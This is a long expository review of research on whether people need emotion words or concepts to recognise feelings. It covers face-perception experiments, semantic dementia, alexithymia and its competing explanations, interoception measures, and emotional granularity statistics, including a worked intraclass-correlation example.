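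Sixty students repeated an emotion word 3 or 30 times, saw a face for a twentieth of a second, and then chose which of two versions of that face, one more intense than the other, they had seen. They were slower to choose after 30 repetitions. The researchers discarded the wrong answers, but the task was so hard that some of the remaining correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Students were wrong on 37% of all trials, and guessing would have made them wrong on about 50%.

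A follow-up experiment had better controls. Participants judged how far apart the eyes were, a task that an emotion label doesn't help with. According to *The role of language in emotion*, participants in the comparison condition repeated an unrelated abstract word, such as "idea", 30 times, so mouth fatigue and boredom were the same in both conditions. Satiating the relevant emotion word still reduced the priming. This is the constructionists' best evidence that word meaning affects how people see a face, not just what they call it.

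Sauter remains unpersuaded by this line of work. In related experiments, speaking during the task removed the category advantage for emotional faces when the speaking trials came in a block, but not when they were mixed with other trials. If categories depended on silent naming, speaking should have disrupted them in both arrangements. She suspects that language influences the decision that follows perception.

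The two sides also disagree about an experiment in which Fugate, Gouzoules and Barrett taught people categories of chimpanzee facial expressions, with or without labels. Gendron and colleagues cite the result as proof that labels can create categorical perception. Sauter replies that neither group showed the usual sign of categorical perception, which is doing better on pairs that cross a category boundary than on pairs that do not.

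The Maya study answers one constructionist reply fairly well. Gendron and colleagues acknowledge that people often do better than chance on face tasks that contain no words, but say that language could still be playing an implicit role. This is hard to rule out for English speakers, but Maya speakers have no separate words for anger and disgust that could play such a role.

### Patients who lose the concept

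Semantic satiation lasts only moments, but people with semantic dementia progressively lose their knowledge of what things are as parts of their temporal lobes waste away. Studying them is therefore a better way to test whether recognition needs a *concept*.

Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss*, asked three patients with semantic memory loss to sort photographs of faces into piles by what the people were feeling. The faces showed anger, disgust, fear, sadness, happiness or no emotion. The patients separated pleasant from unpleasant expressions but did not separate the unpleasant emotions from each other.

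Sauter objects that the patients made only three or four piles, while healthy controls made 7.8 on average. Anyone who sorts six kinds of face into so few piles has to mix some of them, even if they can tell all six apart. She also notes that only two of the three patients mixed the negative emotions more than the controls did, and that the controls did not sort the photographs into the six intended piles.

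Barrett partly answers this in *Semantic dementia patients and the face-sorting task*, a note that accompanies her book *How Emotions Are Made*. She reports that the researchers also gave the patients six emotion words to guide the sorting, but this did not help. Six words suggest six piles, so if the patients used all six and still mixed the faces, the number of piles can't be the explanation.

That detail also distinguishes words from concepts more clearly than anything else in this debate. The patients could not use the words in front of them because they no longer knew what the words meant, while the Maya speakers could tell the expressions apart without having separate words for them.

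Three patients is a small sample, however, and the disease damages more than concepts. Souter, Lindquist and Jefferies (2021) list apathy, reduced empathy and emotional withdrawal among its common effects, any of which might make a person worse at sorting faces. Later work has not settled whether such patients reliably lose the ability to recognise specific emotions while still telling pleasant expressions from unpleasant ones.

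Sauter describes an older case that suggests why the two sides keep getting different answers. A stroke left a man known as LEW with trouble naming things. He performed much like healthy people when asked to find the odd face out or say whether two faces were the same, but he grouped faces unusually when sorting them into piles. Sorting requires deciding which differences count, and a concept seems to matter more for that than for seeing how alike two faces are. The Maya study used comparison and the dementia study used sorting, so both results could well be right.

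### Describing an emotion without naming it

All these tests treat an emotion word such as "angry" as the natural way to report an emotion. Hoemann et al.'s interviews with Hadza people and Americans from North Carolina suggest that this is partly a Western habit. When asked to describe emotional events, the Americans mostly talked about their inner feelings and evaluations, while the Hadza talked more about what people did, how their bodies felt, the physical surroundings, immediate needs and what the event was like for others.

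The team had found the same thing in earlier work with photographs, where Hadza participants described the faces less in terms of mental states and more in terms of actions in a situation. An answer such as "he is about to shout at someone" would probably be marked wrong on a test that required the word "angry", although it could be a good description of an angry man.

People also leave out of a story what they don't think is worth telling. Hoemann et al. treat such choices as evidence of what people find useful to communicate. The interviews therefore can't show that the Hadza fail to notice inner feelings, or that they feel the same things as Americans and merely talk differently.

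When Levy's bereaved man said that he was ill, he left out the connection to his loss. A person can make that connection without an emotion term, by describing the situation, the body and what he wants or doesn't want to do. If the man had said, "My brother died, my body is heavy and I don't want to fish," he would have used no word for sadness, but his neighbours would have known what they needed to know.

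### From other people's faces to one's own feelings

Levy asked whether a man could recognise his own grief, but in nearly all the experiments people judge photographs of strangers. It's unclear how well one ability predicts the other. People might have less need of a concept to recognise their own emotions, because they know what has just happened to them and can feel their heart race. But Sauter, the strongest critic of the view that words are needed, limits her argument to perception and says that language could influence emotional experience.

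The Spanish word *grima*, which names the unpleasant feeling that fingernails on a blackboard produce, offers a rare comparison that concerns people's own reactions. The paper *Grima* asked 116 German, 85 Spanish and 99 American participants to write down which emotion various situations evoked. The Germans and Americans, who have no such word, labelled the blackboard feeling *Ekel* and "disgust" respectively. They had no trouble with more familiar cases, and 93% of the Germans identified disgust at a filthy, clogged toilet.

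So people without the word noticed the feeling and used the nearest label. Fiske's warning applies here too, because "disgust" may be a broader category than its Spanish equivalent, in which case the Americans did not misname the feeling. Researchers could present people with several unpleasant sounds and smells and ask which ones felt alike, without asking for names. If Americans reliably grouped the blackboard with squeaking chalk and apart from the toilet, that would suggest they recognise the distinction and lack only the label.

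None of this evidence supports the idea that people cannot notice a state at all without the concept for it. The dementia patients had lost much of their knowledge of specific emotions but could still tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones. If the same holds for one's own feelings, a person without the concept of grief would at least feel that something was wrong, though these studies don't test that directly.

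The misnaming claim holds up if it is about concepts. The dementia study supports that version, though only weakly, because it had three patients. If the claim is about words, it applies more to what people say than to what they can tell apart. The Maya speakers used the same name for angry and disgusted faces but could still distinguish them in a matching task, so an interviewer who relied on names alone would have missed the difference.

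The satiation experiments favour the weakest version of the claim, that a concept makes recognition faster or more reliable. A brain-imaging study, *Language access differentially alters functional connectivity during emotion perception across cultures*, also fits this version. Showing the word "disgust" before a face changed how brain regions worked together in recent Chinese immigrants to the United States, but not in White Americans. The researchers suggest that the Americans' English emotion concepts were already active, so the word added little. However, they had not predicted an effect for disgust in particular, and the change in brain activity does not show that recognition became more accurate.

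The effects of satiation are small, at 35 to 56 milliseconds in the experiments with 40 and 53 students. But those students had known the word "anger" since childhood and only briefly lost access to it. Someone who never acquired the concept might be at a much greater disadvantage, which satiation experiments cannot measure.

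## Alexithymia: whether the failure lies in words or in access to the feeling

In 1973, the psychotherapist Peter Sifneos coined the word "alexithymia", from the Greek for "no words for emotions". *The Multifaceted Nature of Alexithymia* (2018) traces the term to his patients with psychosomatic illnesses. They had trouble identifying their feelings, finding words for them, and telling them apart from bodily sensations. They also had few fantasies and thought mostly about outward events. In 1976, researchers at a conference in Heidelberg agreed on a definition with much the same features.

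People with alexithymia do have emotions, and some suddenly weep or fly into a rage. But when clinicians question them closely, they usually know very little about what they feel and can't link it to a memory or a particular situation. Levy's bereaved man likewise didn't link what he felt to his loss when he said he was ill.

Alexithymia is a matter of degree and not a psychiatric diagnosis. Hobson, Brewer and colleagues report in *The role of language in alexithymia* (2019) that about 8 to 10% of people in Western samples score above the usual cut-off. Among autistic people, around half do. Alexithymia is also more common in people with eating disorders, schizophrenia, addictions or brain injuries.

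### Knowing the words and not applying them to oneself

Sifneos's patients spoke languages with plenty of emotion words, and most people with alexithymia seem to know these words. In several studies they used fewer emotion words than other people. But in two of those studies they also said less overall, and Hobson and colleagues report that this accounted for the gap.

Eating disorders provide a clearer case. Lee's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Furthering the Multi-Route Model of Alexithymia*, notes that people with these disorders have raised levels of alexithymia. Yet their language abilities for describing emotional states are comparable to those of healthy people, and they score higher than the general population on a reading test.

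Alexithymia differs from hypocognition as Levy described it. The Tahitians he studied lacked clear concepts of some emotions because their culture didn't supply them. People with alexithymia have usually grown up with the concepts and learned the words, but can't tell when those words apply to them. Their difficulty is good evidence that having a concept is not enough to recognise a state in oneself, but much weaker evidence about whether the concept is necessary.

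Alexithymia and hypocognition overlap somewhat. Many people with alexithymia have trouble recognising other people's feelings as well as their own. They tend to do worse at reading emotional faces, although in some samples their lower verbal IQ explains this. A child can also grow up among people who talk about anger constantly and still fail to form a clear concept of it. Wu and Dunning's broad definition would count that child as hypocognitive, so how far the two conditions differ depends partly on what causes alexithymia.

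Hobson and colleagues suggest a way to connect the two literatures that nobody had tried when they wrote. Rates of alexithymia vary between cultures, and if having words for emotions helps prevent it, the rates should be higher where the language has fewer of them. The comparison would be hard to interpret, because a culture where people place little value on sharing feelings might have both fewer words for them and more people who score as alexithymic.

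### Three accounts of what goes wrong

Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister and spends the evening with a tight chest and no appetite. She wonders whether she is coming down with something. Researchers have offered three main explanations for why she doesn't realise she is hurt.

The interoceptive account builds on William James and Carl Lange's idea that people recognise their emotions partly through changes in their bodies. Sensing signals from inside the body is called interoception. The woman may sense these changes only faintly, or she may sense them but be unable to work out what they mean. Either way, she has little evidence of what she feels. If this account is right, she should also have trouble telling apart states unrelated to emotion, such as hunger and tiredness.

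On the language account, she feels the tight chest clearly but never formed a sharp concept of being hurt. Hobson and colleagues describe how children use words to form such concepts. A child hears "angry" when someone steals a friend's toy, when a parent is cross, and during his own tantrum. These scenes have little in common on the surface, but he learns from the shared word that they belong together. A child who struggles with language misses many of these pairings. The account doesn't require the constructionist theory of emotion, because even if basic emotions are innate, children still use language to learn what causes them and how to handle them.

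The remaining account is that she has both the signals and the concept but does not form a mental representation of her own feeling. She might say at once that a friend in her position was hurt. The psychiatrist Richard Lane and his colleagues call this affective agnosia, by analogy with people who see an object clearly but cannot recognise it. They distinguish it from knowing what one feels but being unable to describe it. *The Multifaceted Nature of Alexithymia* summarises a similar proposal by Bird and Viding (2014), who place the fault in a system that represents a person's current emotional state, probably in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Someone with this fault would be aware of having an emotion but unsure which one.

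| Account | What fails | What else should go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interoceptive | Sensing bodily signals, or working out what they mean | Telling hunger, thirst and tiredness apart |
| Language | Forming emotion concepts, or retrieving them | Naming objects, understanding speech |
| Affective agnosia | Forming a representation of one's own feeling | Possibly nothing outside emotion |

The accounts place the failure at different steps between having a feeling and reporting it. Faint bodily signals would make a feeling hard to detect, while poor concepts would leave detection intact but make the feeling hard to identify. Affective agnosia is harder to place because Lane's question allows for people who are unaware of what they feel, whereas in Bird and Viding's version they are still aware of something.

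### The multi-route model

In Hobson and colleagues' multi-route model, identifying a feeling depends on several processes, and a failure in any of them can produce alexithymia. They therefore don't think researchers have to choose between a failure of words and a failure of access to the feeling. Two people might give identical answers on a questionnaire for different reasons.

Their best illustration is frontotemporal dementia, a group of diseases that damage the front and sides of the brain. People with the behavioural variant have emotional problems along with signs of poor bodily sensing, such as eating when full, craving sugar and reacting less to pain. People with semantic dementia, the condition of the patients in the face-sorting study, also recognise emotions poorly. The more trouble they have with emotion words, the more they have with other abstract words. When researchers adjust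 for verbal ability, the emotional deficit shrinks in semantic dementia but not in the behavioural variant.

The review acknowledges two weaknesses in this evidence. It concerns recognising emotion in other people, and nobody had directly compared levels of alexithymia between the two diseases. The statistical adjustment is also poorly suited to this question. Loss of language is part of semantic dementia, so adjusting for it removes some of the disease's effects along with those of the supposed cause.

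Language problems may also lead to poor interoception. A parent who says "You must be hungry" or "You are so tired today" is teaching a child to sort bodily signals as well as emotions. A child who misses this teaching might grow up worse at interoception, and a researcher who tested only interoception would then mistake a language problem for a bodily one. Poor interoception is less likely to cause a general language problem. It could leave a child with few emotion words, but it's hard to see why it would affect the child's grammar.

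A model that allows several routes to alexithymia risks explaining every result. If a patient senses her heartbeat normally, researchers can attribute her alexithymia to language, and if her language is normal too, they can attribute it to something else. They can test the model by specifying in advance which route applies to a group. In anorexia, for example, measures of bodily sensing should predict alexithymia and measures of language should not. In developmental language disorder, where children have lasting trouble with their native language for no obvious reason, measures of language should predict it.

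It is also unclear whether a child with a language disorder, who has trouble describing almost everything, including feelings, has the same condition as an articulate adult who can describe everything except her feelings. Hobson and colleagues leave open what should count as "pure" alexithymia.

### What tests of language show

Researchers dismissed the language account early on because people with alexithymia also did badly on emotion tasks that used no words. Hobson and colleagues reply that a person may have needed language to learn the emotion categories. Tasks without words can also depend on language more than they appear to. In a large group of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, those with worse language also did worse on picture-based reasoning puzzles.

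Lee et al. (2022), in *Furthering the language hypothesis of alexithymia*, pooled 29 studies and found a small correlation of −0.14 between alexithymia and language ability. Language ability would therefore account for about 2% of the variation in alexithymia, so it could hardly be the main cause in most people. (Alexithymia also correlates with emotional granularity at −0.10 across 11 studies.) The language effects were larger in the few studies that compared people with and without language impairments. The multi-route model predicts this pattern, because a route that matters only for some people will have a weak average effect across everyone.

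Correlations like these don't show the direction of cause. Lee partly addressed this by analysing eight years of data that another team had collected on 229 children in Surrey, England. Boys with poor language at age 4 or 5 reported more difficulty telling their emotions apart at 12 or 13 than boys with typical language. The language problem came first, so the later alexithymia cannot have caused it, although some earlier problem might have caused both.

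Deaf children offer something close to a natural experiment. Those born to deaf parents grow up with rich conversation in sign language, while those born to hearing parents often get much less language early on, though their ability to learn it is presumed intact. Hobson and colleagues report that delayed language is associated with poorer recognition of other people's emotions in deaf and hearing-impaired children, and that the gap with hearing children disappears after adjusting for verbal ability. However, as of their review, no study had measured alexithymia in deaf people, so the comparison most relevant to a lack of emotional language was missing.

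Brain injury lets researchers study people who lose some language as adults. In *Language and alexithymia* (2018), Hobson, Hogeveen and colleagues analysed data from 129 Vietnam War veterans with penetrating head wounds and 33 without. Participants named drawings of objects such as an igloo or a sphinx, and none of the answers was an emotion word. They also filled in the standard alexithymia questionnaire, and the researchers removed the part of each questionnaire score that depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress could predict.

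The veterans who were bad at naming objects reported much more difficulty identifying their feelings, by about 1.2 standard deviations, but there were only seven of them. Poor performers on a separate test of following spoken instructions did not differ from the rest, but there were only three.

The brain scans supported the same conclusion. The inferior frontal gyrus includes Broca's area, which people use to produce and understand language. The ten veterans who had lost at least 15% of Broca's area reported more difficulty identifying feelings than veterans with less damage there or none. Damage to Wernicke's area, another classic language region, made no difference.

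Broca's area lies next to the anterior insula, which is important for interoception, and a projectile that reaches the insula has usually passed through Broca's area first. Damage to the two areas was so closely correlated (0.84 for one part of Broca's area) that the researchers could not separate their effects. No veteran had substantial damage to that part of Broca's area without some damage to the insula.

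On the questionnaire, veterans who were poor at naming reported more trouble *identifying* their feelings than the others did, but did not differ reliably in trouble *describing* them. This doesn't fit a simple shortage of words either, because veterans who knew what they felt but couldn't find the word should mainly have reported trouble describing it. The result suggests that finding the name of a thing and working out what it is may rely on some of the same processes. Hobson and colleagues favour this explanation, since a person needs to call up a concept both to name a drawing and to recognise a feeling.

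Lee also studied low alexithymia by comparing professional writers with people who do not write for a living, in a sample of 134. The writers had very low levels of alexithymia. The two groups organised their emotion concepts in similar ways, and this organisation did not predict alexithymia, although on the language account the writers' low levels should come from richer or better organised concepts. The difference between the groups was instead related to how accurately the writers believed they could sense their own bodies.

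### What tests of bodily sensing show

In the usual test of interoception, people sit quietly and count their heartbeats without taking their pulse, and researchers compare the count with a recording. Several studies that Hobson and colleagues cite found that people with alexithymia did worse. They also did worse at judging muscular effort and taste.

*Interoceptive Impairments Do Not Lie at the Heart of Autism or Alexithymia* reaches the opposite conclusion. Among 137 participants, the correlation between counting accuracy and alexithymia was 0.008, effectively zero. The 30 people with high alexithymia were, if anything, slightly more accurate than the other 107. A further experiment found no significant correlation among 46 autistic people or 48 people without autism.

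The findings may conflict because the relationship is curved. *Quadratic Relationship Between Alexithymia and Interoceptive Accuracy* found no linear association but a significant curved one, with alexithymia highest among the people who were least and most accurate at sensing their bodily signals. Some people might miss these signals, while others might notice them constantly but be unable to tell which ones matter. Including the curve in the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 3% to 17%. The result needs replication, particularly because the sample included an extreme alexithymia score.

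The counting test is also a poor measure. A person who knows that hearts usually beat about once a second can do fairly well without feeling anything. Its results also don't consistently agree with those of the other common heartbeat test, in which people judge whether tones are in time with their heart. So the null results are stronger evidence against the claim that people with alexithymia are bad at this task than against the interoceptive account as a whole.

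Questionnaires about bodily sensing give much stronger associations, but these depend on what they cover. Van Bael, Scarfo and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between subjective interoception and alexithymia*, combined 32 studies with 7,819 participants. They analysed each questionnaire separately:

- Confusion about what non-emotional bodily states mean had a correlation of 0.57 with alexithymia.
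- Frequent bodily stress symptoms, such as trouble breathing, had a correlation of 0.36.
- Belief in one's own accuracy at sensing the body had a correlation of −0.30.
- General awareness of bodily sensations had a correlation of −0.05, which was not significant.

This pattern suggests that people with alexithymia notice their bodies about as much as anyone else but struggle to interpret what they notice. However, Gaggero, Bizzego and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying the relationship between alexithymia and subjective interoception*, surveyed 814 people in Italy, the United States and Singapore and found that those with more alexithymia reported both paying less attention to their bodies and sensing them less accurately. The questionnaires differ in whether they cover calm attention or anxious monitoring, which may explain some of the disagreement.

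The strong correlations might also be partly circular. *Importance of considering interoceptive abilities in alexithymia assessment* points out that three items on the standard alexithymia questionnaire concern bodily sensations, so the measures being correlated overlap to some extent. *Minimal Impact of Sensation‐Related Items*, published in late 2025, found that removing such items weakened the correlation with self-rated accuracy by only about 0.06 and left it significant, so the overlap explains only a small part of it. A larger worry is that both measures are self-reports, and someone who thinks poorly of himself may rate himself poorly on both.

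A better test compares a person's report with their bodily response. Gaigg, Cornell and Bird (2016) measured skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat slightly, while participants viewed material chosen to provoke emotion and rated their response on a simple scale. In most people, the ratings match changes in skin conductance to some degree. This match was weaker in participants with higher alexithymia scores, with a correlation of −0.57 between the score and the strength of the match.

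The participants did not have to find any words, so a shortage of words cannot easily explain the result. This is the closest this literature comes to detecting a state that a person fails to report, and researchers can look for the same kind of mismatch in a language model by comparing its internal activity with its self-reports. But skin conductance shows only that someone is aroused, so it can't distinguish fear from excitement or establish that a specific emotion was present and went unrecognised.

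Brain imaging also raises the possibility that people with alexithymia sometimes have less emotion to report. *The Multifaceted Nature of Alexithymia* reviews experiments in which researchers showed participants a sad face for 33 milliseconds, then covered it with a neutral one so that they did not consciously see the sadness. The more trouble participants reported in identifying their feelings, the less their amygdala responded, even after the researchers accounted for anxiety and depression. The amygdala is part of how the brain reacts to emotional events, and this difference appears before participants have tried to name a feeling.

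However, general numbness doesn't explain all of the findings. When researchers stretched participants' colons with a small balloon, those who had more difficulty identifying feelings reported more stress and more intense unpleasant sensations, so they could plainly detect that something was wrong.

### The problem with asking

Nearly all of this research depends on the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale, or TAS-20. People rate their agreement with statements such as "I am able to describe my feelings easily" from one to five. The items cover difficulty identifying feelings, difficulty describing them, and a habit of thinking about outward events. A total of 61 or more out of 100 usually counts as alexithymia. The scale's designers dropped the items about daydreaming from an earlier version, so most studies no longer measure the lack of fantasy that Sifneos noticed.

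To get a high score, a person has to report accurately that he cannot report his feelings accurately. He can do this because he can learn about the difficulty from outward evidence. A man whose wife keeps asking what's wrong, and who never has an answer, can work out that he is bad at reporting his feelings without ever identifying one.

But someone who has never noticed the problem will get a low score. So the questionnaire mostly identifies people who know that something is missing, and it would classify anyone who fits the blindness version of the claim as normal. Studies that rely on it provide little evidence about whether such people exist.

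The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale is one of several checks that don't require people to judge their own ability. People read 20 short scenes, write what they and the other person would feel, and are scored on how specific and complex their answers are. If this scale measured the same thing as the TAS-20, the two should have a strong negative correlation. Across 28 samples and 2,857 people, the correlation is only about −0.12.

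In Lundh and colleagues' 2002 study, almost 20% of participants reported little alexithymia but did worse than others on the scenes, as one would expect if some people with poor emotional awareness don't know they have it. Another 15% reported a lot of alexithymia but did better than others. They may be underrating themselves, and the study also found that high TAS-20 scores went with perfectionism. But they may also be right. Someone who knows what people generally feel after an insult could write an excellent answer and still not know what he is feeling now. The scenes test a person's emotion concepts more directly than his access to his own emotions, so the weak correlation doesn't by itself discredit the questionnaire.

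In a study closer to the real case, Leising and colleagues (2009) had raters who had not seen the patients' questionnaires watch recorded interviews with psychiatric patients and count the emotions they expressed. Patients who reported more difficulty describing their emotions expressed them better than the others.

A study of the Dutch version of an observer scale, which is filled in by people who know the person well, found that its ratings correlated strongly with a structured interview for alexithymia but only weakly with the TAS-20, a self-report questionnaire. Informants can also miss things. People with alexithymia show fewer facial expressions, so a spouse may have little evidence to judge by, and the parents of a child with a language disorder may have language problems themselves.

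The TAS-20 still has some predictive value. Hobson and colleagues note in their review that self-reports of alexithymia predict emotional abilities well, which suggests that many people do have insight into their difficulties. The study of veterans, which Hobson also led, offers more modest support. Veterans with higher TAS-20 scores tended to score lower on two parts of an emotional intelligence test, but the correlations were small (−0.18 and −0.24).

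Critics also charge that the scale largely measures general distress. An unhappy person may agree that his feelings confuse him only because he tends to describe himself negatively. Some evidence supports this. Difficulty identifying feelings, in particular, goes with more negative emotion. Lee found that people with more alexithymia made less consistent choices after learning about emotion concepts, but their anxiety accounted for the inconsistency, and anxious people were just as inconsistent when the concepts concerned temperature.

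Distress can't be the whole explanation, because some findings hold up after researchers control for it, such as the difference between veterans who name their feelings well and those who name them poorly, and the weaker response to hidden sad faces. Still, a study that uses only total TAS-20 scores and doesn't measure anxiety or depression is weak evidence about access to feelings.

### Whether teaching people to name feelings helps

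The three accounts predict different results from treatment. If a patient lacks clear emotion concepts, teaching her to name feelings should help a good deal. If her bodily signals are unreliable, she would have nothing dependable to attach the names to, so training in sensing and interpreting the body should work better. If she has affective agnosia, neither may be enough by itself, and a therapist might have to help her connect her reactions with the events that set them off.

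Existing treatment evidence bears on these predictions only indirectly. Alexithymia tends to make some kinds of psychological therapy less effective, as expected if the therapy relies on patients talking about their feelings, but this doesn't show whether treatment changes alexithymia. Hobson and colleagues mention a pilot study by Dyck and Denver (2003) which suggests that teaching can improve how well deaf children recognise emotions in other people, rather than in themselves, though the evidence is limited.

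In Lee's learning experiments, with samples of 75 and 138 people, alexithymia had no robust association with how well participants learned emotion concepts. This is encouraging because it suggests that people with alexithymia can learn what a therapist teaches. But if they learn emotion concepts as well as anyone else, a failure to learn them is unlikely to be the problem for most of them. This is a reason for caution about vocabulary lessons.

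Hobson and colleagues, writing about brain injury, expect the best treatment to differ between patients. Training people to sense their bodies could help those with poor interoception, such as many autistic people, but do little for those whose main problem is language. A trial could test this by first measuring interoception and language ability, then randomly assigning people to bodily training or lessons in naming feelings, and checking whether each treatment works best for the patients it should suit.

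The outcome measure would matter as much as the treatment. A woman who has learned to call her tight chest "anxiety" may agree that she can describe her feelings easily, which would improve her TAS-20 score even if the feeling was anger. Researchers would need to check whether her emotion ratings had begun to follow her skin conductance, or whether people who know her found her descriptions more accurate.

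## Emotional granularity: whether more precise emotion words improve self-control

People who fill out alexithymia questionnaires judge how well they know their own feelings. Researchers who study emotional granularity instead ask people to rate several emotions repeatedly, then calculate from the ratings how finely each person distinguishes between emotions.

The usual claim is that finer distinctions between emotions help people regulate them. A woman who snaps at her son and feels only "bad" has little to guide her response. If she recognises the feeling as guilt, she can apologise, and if it is exhaustion, she can go to bed. *Natural emotion vocabularies as windows on distress and well-being* (Vine, Boyd and Pennebaker, 2020) notes that popular writers therefore advise readers to learn as many emotion words as possible.

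### How researchers measure granularity

Participants usually report their feelings on a phone several times a day. Matt, Seah and Coifman (2024), in *Effects of a brief online emotion word learning task*, asked students five times a day for a week to rate how strongly they felt fear, sadness, distress, guilt, anger, disgust and shame.

The researchers then check whether a person's ratings of different emotions rise and fall together. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* gives the example of someone who feels angry after missing a promotion, afraid after bad news about their health and sad after criticism. A person with low granularity might report similar amounts of all three emotions after each event.

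Suppose Anna and Ben each rate three emotions on three occasions.

| Occasion | Anna: angry | Anna: sad | Anna: anxious | Ben: angry | Ben: sad | Ben: anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet evening | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A quarrel at work | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| A break-up | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Anna's ratings of anger, sadness and anxiety always go up by the same amount. Anxiety is always slightly higher than the other two, by the same margin, so her ratings show only how bad each occasion was. Ben feels mainly anger after the quarrel and mainly sadness after the break-up.

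An intraclass correlation expresses this as a number. One version, which measures the consistency of single ratings, is

*ICC = (B − E) / (B + (k − 1)E)*

Here *k* is the number of emotions (3). *B* measures how much the average rating differs between occasions. *E* measures the variation left over after allowing for the occasion and for any habit of rating one emotion higher than the others.

Anna has no variation left over, so *E* is 0 and her correlation is *B/B*, or 1. Ben's takes a little more work:

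1. His overall average is 3, and his averages for the three occasions are 4/3, 3 and 14/3. Their squared distances from 3 add up to 50/9. Multiplying by the three emotions gives 50/3, and dividing by 2, one less than the number of occasions, gives *B* = 25/3.
2. The squared distances of all nine ratings from 3 add up to 24. The occasions account for 50/3 of this, and the differences between his averages for the three emotions account for 2. That leaves 16/3, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives *E* = 4/3.
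3. His correlation is (25/3 − 4/3) / (25/3 + 8/3) = 7/11, or about 0.64.

Researchers reverse the correlation so that a higher score means more granularity. If they subtract it from 1, Anna scores 0 and Ben scores about 0.36.

Studies use different versions of the correlation, so their raw figures are hard to compare. *Executive Functions and Emotional Granularity* uses the version for the average of several ratings, which would give Ben 0.84. Matt and colleagues use absolute agreement, which also counts constant differences between emotions. For single ratings, that version would give Anna 12/13, or about 0.92, so always rating anxiety one point higher would count as a little granularity.

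None of these versions measures the size of a person's vocabulary. Anna may know fifty emotion words and still score 0. Matt and colleagues also tested how well their students could tell real English words from invented ones, and the scores were not significantly related to granularity.

The score doesn't measure accuracy either, since nobody has checked whether Ben was really angry after the quarrel. A participant who tapped numbers at random would tend to get a low correlation and so score as highly granular. A man nursing a dying parent might be angry, sad and anxious at once on every bad day. He would get a low granularity score, much like Anna's, even if he described himself perfectly.

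Still, the measure doesn't require people to judge their own ability. In *Operationalizing undifferentiated affect*, Lane and Trull (2022) consider it an advance for this purpose but criticise how earlier studies calculated it.

### People with finer distinctions behave somewhat better

Much of this research goes back to Barrett and colleagues' 2001 paper, "Knowing what you're feeling and knowing what to do about it". *The Role of Emotional Granularity in Emotional Regulation, Mental Disorders, and Well-being* summarises their work as showing that people with low granularity tend to separate emotions only by how pleasant or arousing they are, while people with high granularity use finer categories.

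*Unpacking Emotion Differentiation* (Kashdan, Barrett and McKnight, 2015) reviews the case that emotional granularity improves self-control. When intensely distressed, people with higher granularity are less likely to binge drink, become aggressive or injure themselves. They also have less severe anxiety, and their brains react less to rejection.

These links are weak. A meta-analysis of 17 studies found a correlation of −0.15 between granularity for negative emotions and harmful behaviours, including binge drinking, self-injury and not following treatment. Granularity would therefore account for about 2% of the differences between people in these behaviours. The result was almost the same in clinical and non-clinical samples.

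People who feel worse tend to have lower granularity. In Matt and colleagues' sample, the correlation between granularity and the average intensity of negative emotion was −0.38 in the first week. This could explain part of the link between granularity and harmful behaviour, because unhappy people may drink more whether or not they can tell sadness from anger. In the 11 studies where negative emotion could be adjusted for, the correlation between granularity and harmful behaviour weakened to −0.09, so granularity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in harmful behaviour.

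Causation could also run the other way. *From Knowledge to Differentiation* (Vedernikova, Kuppens and Erbas, 2021) cites evidence that people who are more stressed one day have lower granularity the next. A bad week at work might therefore make it harder for someone to tell their feelings apart and also lead them to drink.

General self-control is a less likely explanation. If it produced both the fine distinctions between emotions and the better behaviour, people with better executive functions, such as holding back an impulse or switching between tasks, should also have higher granularity. *Executive Functions and Emotional Granularity* found no evidence that they do.

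The story of the guilty mother assumes that a precise name helps a person choose the right response. Kalokerinos, Erbas and colleagues tested this in *Differentiate to regulate* (2019), using two studies that followed people's feelings in daily life. Granularity was unrelated to which strategies people chose for managing their feelings, but the strategies worked less well for people with low granularity. So the mother who feels only "bad" may try the same things as anyone else and get less relief. This is a little hard to reconcile with the results on drinking, since drinking to feel better is itself a choice of strategy.

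### Average mood explains most of the link with well-being

In *Complex affect dynamics add limited information to the prediction of psychological well-being*, Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues (2019) combined 15 studies with 1,777 participants. They tested how well 16 measures calculated from repeated mood ratings, including the intraclass correlation, each predicted life satisfaction, depressive symptoms and symptoms of borderline personality disorder.

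Average mood was the best predictor of life satisfaction and depressive symptoms. After Dejonckheere and colleagues accounted for it, each of the more complex measures explained at most a further 2% of the differences in depressive symptoms, 3% in life satisfaction and 7% in borderline symptoms. When they also accounted for how much each person's mood varied, the maximum was 2% for all three. These maximums are across all the complex measures, so granularity may have explained even less.

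*Do complex affect dynamics improve predictions of psychological and behavioral outcomes?* reports similar results for 314 adults who rated their emotions daily for 28 days. Across 117 outcomes, no complex measure improved prediction by more than 5.3% over the average and spread of mood alone. However, the short questionnaire gave participants little opportunity to make fine distinctions.

*Context matters for affective chronometry*, Lapate and Heller's published reply to Dejonckheere and colleagues, defends studying how emotional responses unfold over time. It cites brain-imaging work in which average activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, did not track depression or well-being. The reply doesn't show that granularity in particular adds anything.

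A better defence of granularity is that adjusting for average mood may hide its benefit. If distinguishing emotions finely helps someone calm down, she will spend less time upset, which will improve her average mood. Granularity would then add nothing to a prediction that already includes average mood, even though it had helped. But the same result would appear if granularity had no effect and fell whenever people felt bad. Researchers can't easily tell which is true from correlations between people.

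### A richer vocabulary goes with more distress

Vine and colleagues studied the variety of emotion words that people use without prompting, which is closer to what the popular advice recommends. They asked students to spend 20 minutes writing down whatever passed through their minds, and analysed 1,567 of the essays. A program counted how many of 92 negative emotion words each student used, and divided that number by the length of the essay. Ten uses of "angry" counted as one word.

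Students with a richer negative vocabulary reported more neuroticism (a correlation of 0.17), more depressive symptoms (0.11) and worse health (−0.13). A second study of 35,385 blogs found a similar pattern. However, Vine and colleagues had to infer the bloggers' well-being from other features of their language, such as frequent mentions of illness.

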